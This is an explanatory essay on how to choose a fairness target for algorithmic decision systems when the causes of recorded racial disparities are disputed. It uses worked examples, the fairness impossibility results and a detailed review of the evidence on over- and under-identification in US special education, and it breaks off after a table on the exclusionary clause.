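# Choosing a fairness target for AI when the causes of past disparities are disputed

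## What a recorded disparity can and cannot show

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated decisions treat groups of people fairly, and how to check. Much of the work concerns systems that learn from the files of public agencies. Courts in the United States use software that estimates whether a defendant will offend again, and Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a statistical tool to help screen reports of child maltreatment. To build such a system, developers collect thousands of past cases and use a program to find the patterns that best predict how each case came out. Researchers call the recorded outcome that the program learns to predict its *label*. A label can be a disability classification, a foster placement or an arrest.

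The records of schools, child protection agencies and police show large differences between racial groups. A *disparity* is a difference between groups in how often an agency records or does something, whatever its cause. Researchers disagree about the causes. Some attribute disparities to differences in need or conduct, others to biased decisions, and many suspect both. Anyone who builds or audits a system must still choose a *fairness target*, the pattern of decisions across groups that the system should produce, and different explanations of the same records can lead to opposite targets.

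### Four sources of a recorded difference

Suppose a school district classifies some children as having a disability and gives them extra support, and its files show a higher rate of classification in one racial group than in another. The groups may differ in *true need*, which the decision should track but the files do not show directly. Several people must also act before a child enters the files, and each of them can widen or narrow the gap.

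Somebody has to notice the child and make a referral, and the same is true in child protection. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020), a survey of the field, reports that people in Allegheny County call the child abuse hotline about non-white families at a much higher rate than about white families. This disparity doesn't show its cause either, since more calls could come from more maltreatment, more suspicion, or more contact with people likely to call.

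Next, a decision-maker judges the case. Bias at this step is easier to isolate, because researchers can hold the case constant and vary only the apparent group. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) cites a randomised study in India in which teachers gave lower marks to exams that seemed to come from lower-caste children.

Finally, what the agency records may only stand in for what matters. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses software that American health systems use to pick patients for extra care. The software predicts what a patient will cost, assuming that cost tracks need. But Black and white patients with comparable past needs had very different past costs because they had different access to care. Only 18% of the patients one such model picked were Black.

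Jacobs and Wallach use a term from the social sciences, *construct*, for what these records are supposed to capture. A construct is a property, such as teacher effectiveness or the risk of reoffending, that nobody can observe directly and that researchers must infer from things they can observe. Their simplest example is height. If researchers measure one person many times with an accurate ruler, the errors cancel out in the average. The errors in heights from dating profiles do not cancel, because men and women both overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more. Even a million profiles would give the wrong height gap between the sexes. Error in a label that differs between groups in this way is called *label bias*. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) extends the idea to all human labelling, and treats each label as a mixture of the property of interest and the cognitive,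 contextual and social influences on the person who assigned it.

A model trained on biased labels learns the bias. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) varied both the amount of label bias in the training data and the extent to which the disadvantaged group was left out, and found that label bias affected fairness much more. Collecting more cases from a neglected group, a common remedy, would therefore do little to correct labels that are wrong for that group.

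### One set of records, two readings

Suppose the district has 1,000 children in group A and 1,000 in group B, and classifies 150 children in A and 100 in B. This is *over-representation* of group A, which makes up half of the children but 60% of those classified.

Under reading 1, 100 children in each group have the need. The district has found all of them but has also wrongly classified 50 children in A (*over-identification*). Under reading 2, 200 children in A and 100 in B have the need. Every classification is correct, but the district has missed 50 children in A (*under-identification*).

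| | Group A, reading 1 | Group A, reading 2 | Group B, both readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified | 150 | 150 | 100 |
| Have the need | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Classified without the need | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Missed despite the need | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| False positive rate | 5.6% (50 of 900) | 0% | 0% |
| False negative rate | 0% | 25% (50 of 200) | 0% |
| Share of classified children with the need | 67% | 100% | 100% |
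| Share of unclassified children with the need | 0% | 5.9% (50 of 850) | 0% |

The files are identical under both readings, but the right number of classifications for group A is 100 under reading 1 and 200 under reading 2. The district should therefore withdraw 50 classifications if reading 1 is correct, or look for 50 more children if reading 2 is correct.

If the district also kept referral records, they would rule out some explanations, but both readings would still be possible. Suppose the records showed that teachers had referred 200 children in A and evaluators had confirmed 150 of them. Perhaps 100 of the 200 had the need and evaluators wrongly confirmed 50 of the others, or perhaps all 200 had it and evaluators wrongly turned 50 away. Kilbertus uses causal diagrams to show more generally that two different accounts of how the data arose can produce exactly the same frequencies for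 every combination of recorded values and still require different verdicts on fairness.

A statistically adjusted comparison can mislead because it leaves out something relevant (omitted-variable bias) or because it adjusts for something that should not excuse the difference (included-variable bias). Checking one set of records against another with the same flaw does not help. As Jacobs and Wallach note, a risk score built on arrests will agree with other scores built on arrests, and the agreement gives false comfort. Evidence from outside the files could distinguish between the readings. One example is a fresh assessment of a random sample of all 2,000 children, provided that people agree on what the assessors should look for.

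### Three fairness criteria and their conflict

Researchers have proposed many statistical tests of fairness. Three come up constantly.

*Demographic parity* requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group. The district fails this test because its rate is 15% in A and 10% in B. An auditor can run the test with only the files, and the result is the same on both readings. The test does not set the overall rate, so the district would pass with 100 positive decisions in each group or with 150 in each.

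*Equal error rates* means that each group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The false positive rate is the share of children without the need whom the district classifies anyway, and the false negative rate is the share of children with the need whom it misses. The district fails this target on both readings, but because of different errors. On reading 1, it classifies 5.6% of the children without the need in A and none of those in B. On reading 2, it misses a quarter of the children with the need in A and none of those in B.

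*Calibration* requires that a given score correspond to the same frequency of the outcome in each group. A yes-or-no classification has only two scores to check. On reading 1, "yes" is miscalibrated because 67% of classified children in A have the need, compared with 100% in B. On reading 2, "yes" is calibrated but "no" is not, because 5.9% of unclassified children in A have the need, compared with none in B.

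Under reading 1, a district that classified exactly the right children would pass all three tests. Under reading 2, it would classify 200 children from one group and 100 from the other, so it would fail demographic parity but pass the other two tests.

No real system is that accurate, and once a system makes mistakes the criteria conflict further. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that a risk score can satisfy calibration and a generalised form of equal error rates together only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal *base rates*, meaning the same share of members who truly have the property. The result covers human decision-makers as much as software. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that shows why. Write p for the base rate, PPV for the share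 of classified people who have the property, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Under reading 2, the base rates are 20% in A and 10% in B. A system might find 80% of the children with the need in each group, and 80% of its classifications in each group might be correct. In A it classifies 200 children, including 40 of the 800 without the need, which is a false positive rate of 5%. In B it classifies 100, including 20 of the 900 without the need, which is a rate of 2.2%. A child without the need is therefore more than twice as likely to be classified in A as in B. To raise the false positive rate in B to 5%, the system would have to misclassify 45 children there, and then only 64% of classifications in B would be correct, against 80% in A. If the system still finds 80% of the children with the need in each group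 and makes any false positives, it cannot equalize both the false positive rate and the share of classifications that are correct.

American courts use a tool called COMPAS to score defendants' risk of reoffending. ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a high-risk score. Northpointe, which makes the tool, replied that defendants with high-risk scores were equally likely to reoffend in both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded reoffending rates differed. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, the rate was 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

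Whether the criteria conflict, though, depends on the disputed fact. If reading 1 is correct, the base rates are equal and the theorem does not rule out a system that meets all three criteria. Even then, an auditor who took the district's own classifications as the truth would calculate base rates of 15% and 10% and conclude that no system could meet all three.

### Measuring fairness with labels in dispute

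Anyone working from the files has the same problem as that auditor. The table above compares classifications with true need, which the files don't record. Equal error rates and calibration both compare decisions with outcomes, but in practice the outcomes are labels, so reporting an error rate means taking a position on how good the labels are. If a program copies the district's past decisions exactly and is tested against those decisions, it will have no false positives, no false negatives and perfect calibration in both groups. The test will not detect the 50 mistakes in group A, whichever 50 they are.

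Recent experiments on images show how far off such a test can be. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) deliberately corrupted the labels in several image collections and kept the clean ones for comparison. In a collection of celebrity photographs, when the corruption rose from 50% to 75%, the gap in performance between groups shrank from 11.4% to 10.0% as measured against the corrupted labels, but grew from 5.5% to 17.0% as measured against the clean ones. Developers who worked to close the gap they measured with the corrupted labels could have made the real gap worse.

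The opposite error can also occur. *False Confidence* (2026) scored one set of predictions about images of the neck vertebrae twice, once against experts' labels and once against labels from a machine. None of 63 comparisons between groups was statistically significant with the experts' labels, but 11 were with the machine's. The machine labels resembled the model's output so closely that they removed ordinary noise, which let clinically trivial differences pass the threshold for significance. Neither experiment measured how large the distortion is in a school district or a police force. Both had clean or expert labels for comparison, which a district lacks.

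Labels are often missing as well as doubtful. A bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan, and a school learns what an evaluation would find only if someone refers the child. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) points out that a system can look fair among the people it accepted while the groups differ in the whole population. It proposes predicting the missing outcomes and including them in the test, so the result depends on how accurate the predictions are.

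Chouldechova concedes that the COMPAS data record only the offences that came to light, although the outcome of interest is any new offence. In the national figures she cites, police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. She writes that findings about fairness may be misleading if offenders in one group are more likely to escape detection.

This limits how much practical guides can help in choosing a criterion. Makhlouf and colleagues offer a decision diagram based partly on whether a reliable record of the truth exists and whether base rates differ between groups. Both considerations are sensible, but the parties to the disputes over special education, child protection and policing disagree about them.

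### Two worldviews and the positions between them

*On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) introduced the terms that most later work on this problem uses. It distinguishes the *construct space*, which holds the properties a decision-maker would like to base a decision on, from the *observed space*, which holds the measurements available. For example, a college might want to admit students with perseverance, which belongs to the construct space, but have only their answers to a questionnaire about perseverance, which belong to the observed space. A decision system can use only the observed space, but whether its decisions are fair depends on the construct space, which nobody sees. Any claim of fairness therefore needs an assumption about how the two spaces relate.

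They describe two such assumptions and call them worldviews. "What you see is what you get" holds that the measurements reproduce the real differences between people almost exactly. For the district, this means the files are right that 150 children in A and 100 in B have the need. "We're all equal" holds that the groups have practically the same distribution in the construct space, so any sizeable gap in the measurements comes from the measurement process. Reading 1 is only one case of this, because the assumption sets the gap at zero but leaves the level open. It would fit equally well if 150 children in each group had the need, and the district's error would then be 50 missed children in B.

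Friedler and colleagues show that each worldview needs its own kind of mechanism. If the measurements are accurate, a rule that treats people with similar measurements similarly will be fair, and a rule that forces equal results on the groups will not. If the groups are equal and the measurements are skewed, the rule that forces equal results will be fair and the other will not. In *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, Yeom and Tschantz (2018) test each of the named criteria on whether it stops a system from showing a larger gap than the true one, and whether a perfectly accurate system would pass it. Demographic parity meets both conditions if the groups are equal, and equal error rates, tested against the labels, meet both if the labels are accurate. Predictive parity, the part of calibration that concerns positive decisions, fails under either worldview, because a system can satisfy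 it while giving almost everyone in one group a "yes" and almost everyone in the other a "no".

In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) is more favorable to calibration and considers it a reasonable choice for someone who trusts the measurements. He argues more broadly that the conflict between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups is mostly a conflict of worldviews. Unlike people who trust the scores, those who think members of one group find it harder to reach a given score have a reason to treat equal scores differently.

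Yeom and Tschantz think both worldviews are unlikely to be true in practice and propose a scale between them. A number α, from 0 to 1, gives the true gap as a fraction of the recorded gap. In the district, where the recorded gap is 50 children per 1,000, the true gap is zero at α = 0 (as on reading 1), 25 at α = 0.5, and 50 at α = 1. Even at α = 1, the district could have the right totals but the wrong children. Setting α too low makes a system less accurate, and setting it too high lets the system exaggerate the true gap. Yeom and Tschantz would have "social research and public dialogue" determine the value.

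Reading 2 does not fit on this scale. Its true gap is 100 children, twice the recorded one, so α would be 2. Much of this literature started from lending, hiring and criminal justice, where the worry is that records exaggerate a group's failings, and the scale does not allow for records that understate a group's need. Friedler and colleagues' formal definition of biased measurement would cover both directions, but in both of their worked counterexamples, measurement widens the gap between the groups. Where classification brings help, records can plausibly hide need, and a system designer who considers only the range from "all equal" to "the files are right" rules out that possibility without giving a reason.

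### Facts, definitions and obligations

As presented so far, the two readings disagree about whether 100 or 200 children in group A have the need, which a good enough study would settle. Some disputes are factual in this way, but in others the two sides would still disagree after seeing the study's results.

Suppose everyone agrees on every test score and every child's history. In each group, 100 children have a difficulty that meets a narrow definition of the disability. In group A, another 100 struggle just as much, but because of something the narrow definition excludes, such as poor early schooling. Reading 1 is right under the narrow definition, and reading 2 is right under a wider one that counts any child who struggles that much. The parties now disagree about what counts as need, and more data cannot settle that. Jacobs and Wallach call a construct *essentially contested* when people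 hold several conflicting understandings of it, and they ask anyone measuring it to state which understanding they have chosen.

People who agree on the facts and the definition can still disagree about what the groups are owed. Friedler and colleagues allow that someone might adopt "we're all equal" as a policy, treating groups as equal while knowing that they currently differ. They see no need for a separate assumption because the mathematics is the same. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020) object that this merges two beliefs. One is that the groups have equal abilities now and the measurement is wrong. The other is that the groups were born with equal potential, but unequal schools, incomes and connections have since made their abilities differ. Hertweck and colleagues call this effect "life's bias".

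Hertweck and colleagues borrow an example from Binns, in which a bank's files show that women repay loans less often than men. If lenders have quietly given men more time to pay, the files are misleading about how reliable women are. If women have less money because they are more often single parents, the files are accurate, and the remaining issue is whether a bank should count the consequences of this against them. They conclude that the answer depends on a theory of justice as well as on facts, because people disagree about which inherited or social differences are unjust. They add that a difference in treatment can be just, such as spending more to detect a genetic disease in the population where it is common. By the same reasoning, someone who thinks that injustice caused greater need in group A might want the district to classify more children in that group rather than fewer.

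Most real cases combine these issues. Someone who says that a district classifies too many children from group A as disabled may mean that its evaluators misjudge them, that its definition of disability wrongly includes the effects of bad teaching, or that the group should not be given a stigmatising label more often than others, whatever its needs. A fresh assessment of the children could refute the claim about misjudgement, but it would not answer the objection to the definition. It might strengthen the complaint about stigma by showing that the extra classifications are accurate and will therefore continue.

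## Special education: the evidence for over- and under-identification

About 7.5 million children in the United States, 15% of public school students, receive special education under the federal Individuals with Disabilities Education Act. The process usually starts when a teacher refers a child for evaluation because of poor schoolwork or behavior, though parents and doctors can also request one. School staff test and observe the child. A team that includes the parents then decides whether the child has one of the disabilities listed in the law and needs special education because of it. If the child qualifies, the team writes an *individualized education program*, which lists the services the school must provide. Teachers make about three-quarters of referrals, and the evaluation usually confirms them, so teachers' decisions to refer largely determine which children the school classifies.

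Some special education categories depend more on evaluators' judgment than others. A hearing test can establish deafness, but no comparable test exists for a *specific learning disability*, such as dyslexia, or for *emotional disturbance*, the law's term for serious emotional and behavioral disorders. Evaluators have to decide how far behind other children a child must be to qualify, and whether the difficulty comes from a disability or from poor teaching, poverty or limited English. Mild intellectual disability also depends heavily on judgment, as does attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which schools record under "other health impairment".

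### Raw rates and a missing database

The usual measure of disparity is a *risk ratio*, the share of a group's children in special education divided by the share among all other children. In federal figures for fall 2016, reported by the National Center for Learning Disabilities (NCLD, 2020), the ratio was 1.7 for American Indian and Alaska Native students, 1.5 for Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, 1.4 for Black students, 1.0 for Hispanic students, 0.9 for white students and 0.5 for Asian students.

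Disparities vary around these averages by disability category and place. According to Child Trends' *Policymakers cannot ignore the overrepresentation of black students in special education*, Black children are twice as likely as others to be classified as having an emotional disturbance, and the gaps in some districts are far larger than the national ones. NYU Steinhardt's *New Study Shows Racial, Gender Discrepancies in Special Education Services* describes research by Rachel Fish, a sociologist of education, on more than 2,000 Wisconsin schools. White students there more often received services for higher-status disabilities than Black, Latino and Asian students did, while Black and Indigenous students more often received them for lower-status disabilities.

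Concern about over-representation is older than the federal law. In 1968 Lloyd Dunn, a special education researcher, questioned separate classes for children whom schools then called "mildly retarded", many of whom came from poor and minority families. In 2002 a National Research Council report, edited by Suzanne Donovan and Christopher Cross, reviewed the data collected since then and warned against basing policy on raw rates. The central difficulty was a lack of data. In Education Next's *Race, Poverty, and Interpreting Overrepresentation in Special Education*, the public policy scholar Nora Gordon quotes the report's conclusion that whether schools classify each group in proportion to its need is a question "for which no database currently exists".

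### Comparing children with similar achievement

Paul Morgan, then at Pennsylvania State University, and George Farkas, at the University of California, Irvine, studied this question using a federal survey that followed children from the start of kindergarten in 1998 to the end of eighth grade. The survey recorded test scores, family circumstances and teachers' ratings of behavior, none of which the federal counts include. *Minorities Are Disproportionately Underrepresented in Special Education* (Morgan, Farkas and colleagues, 2015) used a sample of 20,100 children. Special education teachers reported which of five disabilities, if any, each child received services for.

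The statistical model estimated the chance that a school would classify a child at each stage if it had not already done so. It compared children with similar reading and math scores, similar ratings for disruptive behavior and self-control, and similar family income and parental education. It also adjusted for birth weight, health insurance, the mother's age and marital status, home language and state.

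After these adjustments, Black children had much lower odds of classification than white children in all five categories. The odds ratio was 0.42 for learning disabilities, meaning a Black child's odds were 42% of those of a similar white child. It was 0.37 for speech or language impairments, 0.43 for intellectual disabilities, 0.36 for emotional disturbance and 0.23 for health impairments. For Hispanic children, the ratios were 0.71 for learning disabilities, 0.67 for speech or language impairments and 0.27 for health impairments. The paper's graphs of classification over time suggest a smaller difference in learning disabilities than the 0.42 ratio does, with about 33 of 1,000 Black children classified by the end of eighth grade, against 51 of 1,000 similar white children.

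Morgan, Farkas and colleagues (2017), in *Replicated Evidence of Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Disability Identification*, repeated the analysis with much larger samples, including ones of 183,570, 165,540 and 48,560 students. Much of the data came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test given to a sample of students across the country. They controlled for fewer factors (achievement, poverty, gender and whether the child was still learning English), but some models compared only children in the same school. Minority children were again less likely than similar white children to be classified as having a disability, in elementary, middle and high school and at every level of achievement.

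Chalkbeat, an education news site, reports that schools had classified about 75% of the lowest-achieving white boys in fourth grade as needing special education, but under 50% of Black boys with equally low achievement. Across all students, the rates were 15% for Black students and 13% for white students.

Both patterns can hold at once because low scores are more common among Black children. In the Learning Disabilities Association of America interview *Uncovering Inequities in Special Education* (2025), Morgan describes newer work on children who score in the lowest tenth in reading. At the start of kindergarten, this group includes about 5% to 6% of white and Asian children and about 15% to 20% of Black, Hispanic and American Indian children. Suppose that 6% of white children and 18% of Black children have very low scores, and that schools classify 60% of the low-scoring white children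 and 45% of the low-scoring Black children. Among the remaining children, schools classify 10% of white children and 8% of Black children. A Black child is then less likely to be classified than a white child with similar scores, yet schools classify 14.7% of Black children overall and 13% of white children.

In *Are Black Children Disproportionately Overrepresented in Special Education?* (2016), Morgan and colleagues also reviewed 22 earlier studies that adjusted for at least one other factor. Findings of over-representation were less common in studies that used data on individual children, nationally representative samples and a control for each child's achievement. Of 48 estimates from the strongest studies by these standards, one showed significant over-representation of Black children. This evidence is weaker than the count suggests. The 48 estimates were not independent tests, since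 several can come from one study, and the review rated studies more highly if they controlled for achievement, although whether to do so is disputed.

More recent studies also find under-identification. The University at Albany reports that a 2025 article by Morgan and Eric Hengyu Hu in *Educational Researcher* found that schools were less likely to classify Black and Hispanic children, and children from non-English-speaking homes, as having disabilities than similar white or English-speaking children. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Learning Disabilities Identification in U.S. Elementary Schools* (2026), also by Morgan and Hu, used national test data from 2003 to 2022. According to the university, it found that schools still under-identified learning disabilities among students of color, though the gap had narrowed, and it found no sign of over-identification. *Examining the Relationship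 Between Community Resources and Early Disability Identification*, by other researchers, found that Black and Hispanic children were about 41% less likely than similar white children to have a disability classification by kindergarten.

Medical evidence makes under-identification more plausible. Gordon cites a study of children on Medicaid, public health insurance for people with low incomes, in which white children with autism were diagnosed more than a year earlier than Black children with autism. Morgan and colleagues also suggest that some minority families see doctors less often, that some decline an evaluation because of stigma, and that a child in a struggling school may not stand out enough for a teacher to refer them.

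But all of these comparisons use the white classification rate as the standard, so calling a lower rate under-identification assumes that the white rate is about right. If schools classify 75% of the lowest-achieving white boys and under half of comparable Black boys, they may be missing Black boys who need help, or they may be classifying white boys who are only behind in their schoolwork.

### Objections to the samples and the conclusion

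In *Risks and Consequences of Oversimplifying Educational Inequities* (2016), Skiba, Artiles and colleagues argued that the 2015 paper used an unsuitable sample, drew a conclusion that neither earlier research nor its own analysis adequately supported, and ignored how complicated the problem is.

The objection to the 2015 paper's sample starts from a mismatch with federal counts, which show over-representation of minority children. The paper reports that, before any adjustment, its survey showed no significant over-representation in any of the five categories and under-representation in two. Daniel Losen, a civil rights researcher and one of Skiba's co-authors, told Samuels (2015, *Study on Minorities in Special Education Proves Provocative*) that the paper's team had "started with a sample that proved their point".

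Morgan replied that the survey was meant to represent the country, and that the state counts behind the federal figures cannot be adjusted for other factors. The 2015 paper adds that the survey followed a single cohort through eighth grade, while the federal figures cover every grade in a single year, and that the two are broadly consistent after accounting for this. This answers part of the objection, but it does not explain why the survey does not show the raw racial gap. Gordon describes an earlier analysis of the same survey, by Hibel, Farkas and Morgan, that did find Black children more likely to be in special education before any adjustment for family background. That study looked at special education as a whole, while the 2015 paper modeled each disability separately.

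The sample is also small for rare disabilities. Only 0.7% of the children, or roughly 140 of the 20,100, had an intellectual disability classification. Amanda Sullivan, who studies disparities in special education at the University of Minnesota, raised this problem in *Are There Too Few Minority Students in Special Education?* (Samuels, 2016). She added that a national average can hide over-representation in some regions and categories, and that a child who struggles at school does not necessarily have a disability. Farkas, however, told Samuels that his findings "really can't be questioned at all".

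Morgan told Education Week (2017) that his team had designed the 2017 study to address criticism of the sample. The study is large enough to avoid the problem of small numbers, at least for the more common disabilities. But the national test excludes students who cannot take it even with accommodations. Morgan and Hu acknowledge this limitation in their autism research in an article that Spill republished. The exclusion matters most for severe disabilities and much less for dyslexia.

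A larger sample also does not settle whether researchers should compare children with equal test scores. In *A Critical Appraisal of the Evidence on Racial Disproportionality in Special Education* (2025), Fish, Shores and Souto-Maior call the under-representation findings "questionable" because of the factors the studies adjust for and the quality of their data.

### Gaps that remain within income groups

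Apart from bias, the obvious possible explanation for over-representation is poverty. Gordon reports that 36% of Black children lived in poor families in 2015, compared with 12% of white children, and that Black children are more than twice as likely as white children to have elevated blood lead levels. If such differences explain the whole gap, it should disappear when researchers compare children with similar family incomes.

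Todd Grindal and colleagues (2019) made that comparison with student records from three states. *Race Placed* (Murphy, Cole and Bolte, 2024) reports that, after they accounted for income, racial gaps remained in who received special education and where schools taught those students. Murphy and colleagues also analyzed a statewide sample and found that Black students were more likely to have a classification and to learn in more restrictive settings, meaning apart from other children for more of the day. Gordon cites similar evidence from one Midwestern city, where Sullivan and Bal found that adjusting for socioeconomic background shrank the gap but left Black students more likely than others to be in special education.

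In the national survey, the difference between Black and white children disappeared when Hibel and colleagues added family socioeconomic status to their model, and it reversed when they also added a test score. Part of the disagreement with studies based on school records may come from how hardship was measured. The survey combined household income with both parents' education and occupations. School records usually show only whether a child qualifies for free or reduced-price lunch, and Black children in that broad group may be poorer on average than the white children in it. If so, adjusting for lunch status would leave some of the effect of poverty in the racial gap. This can't explain everything, because a true difference between states or districts would produce the same pattern.

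Income is also an imperfect guide to need. A Census Bureau paper, *School-Based Disability Identification Varies by Student Family Income*, examined 504 plans, which give students with disabilities accommodations outside special education. Students from the highest-income families were twice as likely to have one, the reverse of the pattern in special education. The paper concludes that need alone cannot explain the differences between income groups. Some families are probably better than others at getting the kind of help they want.

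### What experiments on teachers show

Fish ran an experiment in which 70 third-grade teachers from 14 public elementary schools in one district read descriptions of fictional boys and rated how likely they were to refer each boy for testing. The descriptions varied the boy's race or ethnicity, whether he was learning English, and his academic and behavioral strengths and difficulties.

The direction of the bias depended on whether a student's difficulty was academic or behavioral. Teachers were more likely to refer white boys than Black and Latino boys for extra academic help, according to Colorlines. When the problem was behavior, they more often saw Black boys as having social or emotional problems that needed outside help, according to *Does Race Cloud Teachers Decisions on Student Assignments to Special Education?* (2016) in The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education. The same teachers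 thus showed the under-identification Morgan describes when the difficulty was academic and the over-identification his critics describe when it was behavioral. Fish told Chalkbeat (*When is a student ‘gifted’ or ‘disabled’?*, 2016) that a behavioral label is likely to bring stigma and exclusion from ordinary classrooms, so for the children concerned, one error would not make up for the other.

If teachers judge the same behavior more harshly in Black boys, the 2015 result on emotional disturbance is also harder to interpret. Morgan and colleagues compared children whom teachers had rated as equally disruptive, but a Black child and a white child with the same rating might not have behaved the same way.

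The experiment was small and limited to a single district. Not every such study finds bias. *Teacher Ratings of Problem Behaviors* (2015) describes an online experiment in which participants read about a hypothetical child who was African American, Asian American or European American. The child's race did not affect their behavior ratings or referrals. Participants in either experiment may also have guessed its purpose and answered more carefully than they would in a classroom.

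Cassandra Hart and Constance Lindsay studied actual classifications in North Carolina records from 2007–08 to 2012–13. According to UC Davis, the records included 546,433 observations, each covering one Black student in one year. Education Week's *One Group of Teachers Is Less Likely to Identify Black Students* (2024) reports that Black boys with a Black teacher were 18% less likely to enter special education. *Study* (2024), a release from the American Educational Research Association (AERA), adds that the link was strongest for boys from poorer families. Murphy and colleagues found a similar link in their statewide data.

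This is good evidence that classification depends on the teacher as well as the child, but it does not show which teachers are right. Non-Black teachers may mistake ordinary behavior for a disability, or Black teachers may be slower to refer boys who would benefit. Black teachers may also teach the boys more effectively, so that fewer of them come to need help.

### Florida: opposite errors in different schools

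Most of the studies so far adjust either for achievement, which schools themselves affect, or only for a rough measure of income. In Education Next's *Segregation and Racial Gaps in Special Education* (2021), Todd Elder, David Figlio and colleagues compare children using information from their birth certificates, which schools could not have influenced. They linked Florida school records to the birth certificates of children born in the state between 1992 and 2002 and followed 869,000 of them from kindergarten to fourth grade. The certificates record a baby's weight, gestational age and medical complications, along with the mother's health, education and marital status.

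The researchers first measured how such characteristics predict special education among white children. They then used the result to predict how many Black and Hispanic children would be in special education if schools treated them like white children with the same characteristics.

| | White, actual | Black, actual | Black, predicted | Hispanic, actual | Hispanic, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
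| Kindergarten | 11.6% | 9.0% | 12.5% | 7.5% | 10.6% |
| Fourth grade | 15.2% | 15.7% | 18.1% | 13.7% | 14.8% |

By fourth grade the raw rates for Black and white children were almost the same, but the rate for Black children was 13% below the prediction. Under-identification therefore appeared even without adjustment for test scores, which strengthens Morgan's case considerably. The exception was intellectual disability, which schools identified more often in Black children than in white children with similar birth characteristics. Morgan and colleagues had found the opposite after adjusting for achievement.

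The direction of the gap also depended on a school's racial makeup. A Black fourth grader was 3.8 percentage points more likely than a comparable white child to have a special education classification in schools where fewer than 10% of students were minorities, but 5.3 points less likely in schools where more than 90% were. For Hispanic children, the figures were 2.0 points more likely and 2.0 points less likely. Most Black children in the United States attend schools where white students are a minority, so a study that averages over all schools can find under-identification even if many mostly white schools over-identify.

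Elder and colleagues tested several explanations for the pattern. The results held when they used the schools near each child's home at birth, which suggests that the pattern did not arise because parents of children with disabilities chose particular schools. School poverty explained most of the pattern for Hispanic children but not for Black children. A shortage of money for extra services seemed unlikely to be the cause, because schools with many minority students classified more children as gifted than predicted, which also costs money.

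One remaining explanation is that teachers may judge each child against classmates, so the same difficulty looks more serious in a school where most children are healthy and doing well. Another is that children may attract more attention when their race makes them stand out. Comparison with classmates cannot fully explain the pattern, because white children were slightly more likely to have a classification in schools with more minority students. The study does not establish that segregation causes the pattern, and birth records do not cover later events in a child's life, including exposure to lead.

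The Florida pattern is harder to deal with when training a system on such files than a bias that always runs the same way. If the predictions are close to true need, the training labels identify too many Black children in some schools and too few in others. Raising every Black child's score by the same amount could correct the statewide average while making over-identification worse in mostly white schools.

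### What both camps accept

Neither side disputes the federal counts. Morgan told the Learning Disabilities Association of America that his research also shows raw over-representation and that bias may occur "in certain cases or certain contexts". Losen told Samuels that under-representation is a problem in some situations, though not the national problem that Morgan describes. Both sides accept that minority children more often face conditions that can cause disabilities. Morgan uses this to explain the raw rates. The NCLD, which sees bias in identification, lists low birth weight and lead exposure among the risks that come with poverty.

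The database that the National Research Council found missing in 2002 still doesn't exist. Morgan concedes that his studies "can't directly observe whether the children have disabilities", and the federal counts record only what schools decided. The Department of Education had begun collecting data for a new survey of the 2024 kindergarten cohort, with the detailed measures of achievement and behavior that made the earlier comparisons possible. Morgan says the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, canceled the survey.

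## Special education: which differences to control for

The two sides disagree about which children to compare, so more surveys of the kind Morgan uses would not settle the dispute. Morgan compares Black and white children with similar test scores and family backgrounds. His critics reply that two children can have the same low score for different reasons, and that the law may entitle only one of them to special education. If low scores tend to have different causes in the two groups, schools could judge every child correctly and still place low-scoring Black children in special education less often than low-scoring white children.

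### The exclusionary clause

Specific learning disability is the most common category in special education. *Determining the existence of a specific learning disability*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, sets out the criteria. A child must be behind the standard for their age or grade in at least one of eight areas, such as basic reading or mathematical calculation, despite suitable teaching. The child must also either have made too little progress with research-based help or show a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that the school's team considers relevant. The team cannot find a learning disability if the problem is "primarily the result of" another disability, cultural factors, limited English, or environmental or economic disadvantage. It must also consider evidence that qualified staff had taught the child reading and math properly.

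*What a Specific Learning Disability Is Not*, a guide from the NCLD (Whittaker and Ortiz, 2025), traces these exclusions to Samuel Kirk, who introduced the term "learning disability" in 1962. The idea was that a learning disability is *unexpected* underachievement. Children who were behind for more obvious reasons could get help from other federal programs, such as Title I, which pays for extra support in poor schools. According to the guide, the exclusions were also meant to stop schools from classifying too many poor children and children of color.

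The exclusion for economic disadvantage is part of the definition of a learning disability. A separate rule, eCFR's *Determination of eligibility* (2006), covers every disability category. It forbids schools to classify a child as disabled if the determining factor is poor teaching in reading or math, or limited English, but it does not list poverty.

A team applying the clause has to decide which cause is primary, although a child can be poor, badly taught and dyslexic at the same time. A researcher using a national survey has the same problem, with less information about each child.

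### Equal treatment that looks unequal

Suppose 100 of 1,000 Black children and 100 of 1,000 white children have a learning disability. All 200 score low on a reading test, and schools give them special education. Of the 900 other children in each group, 20% of the Black children and 5% of the white children also score low, because nobody has taught them to read properly. Under the exclusionary clause, schools correctly leave these children out of special education.

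| | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Low scorers | 280 | 145 |
| Low scorers in special education | 100 (36%) | 100 (69%) |
| Missed, if the other low scorers only lack teaching | 0 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Missed, if the other low scorers have a disability | 180 of 280 (64%) | 45 of 145 (31%) |

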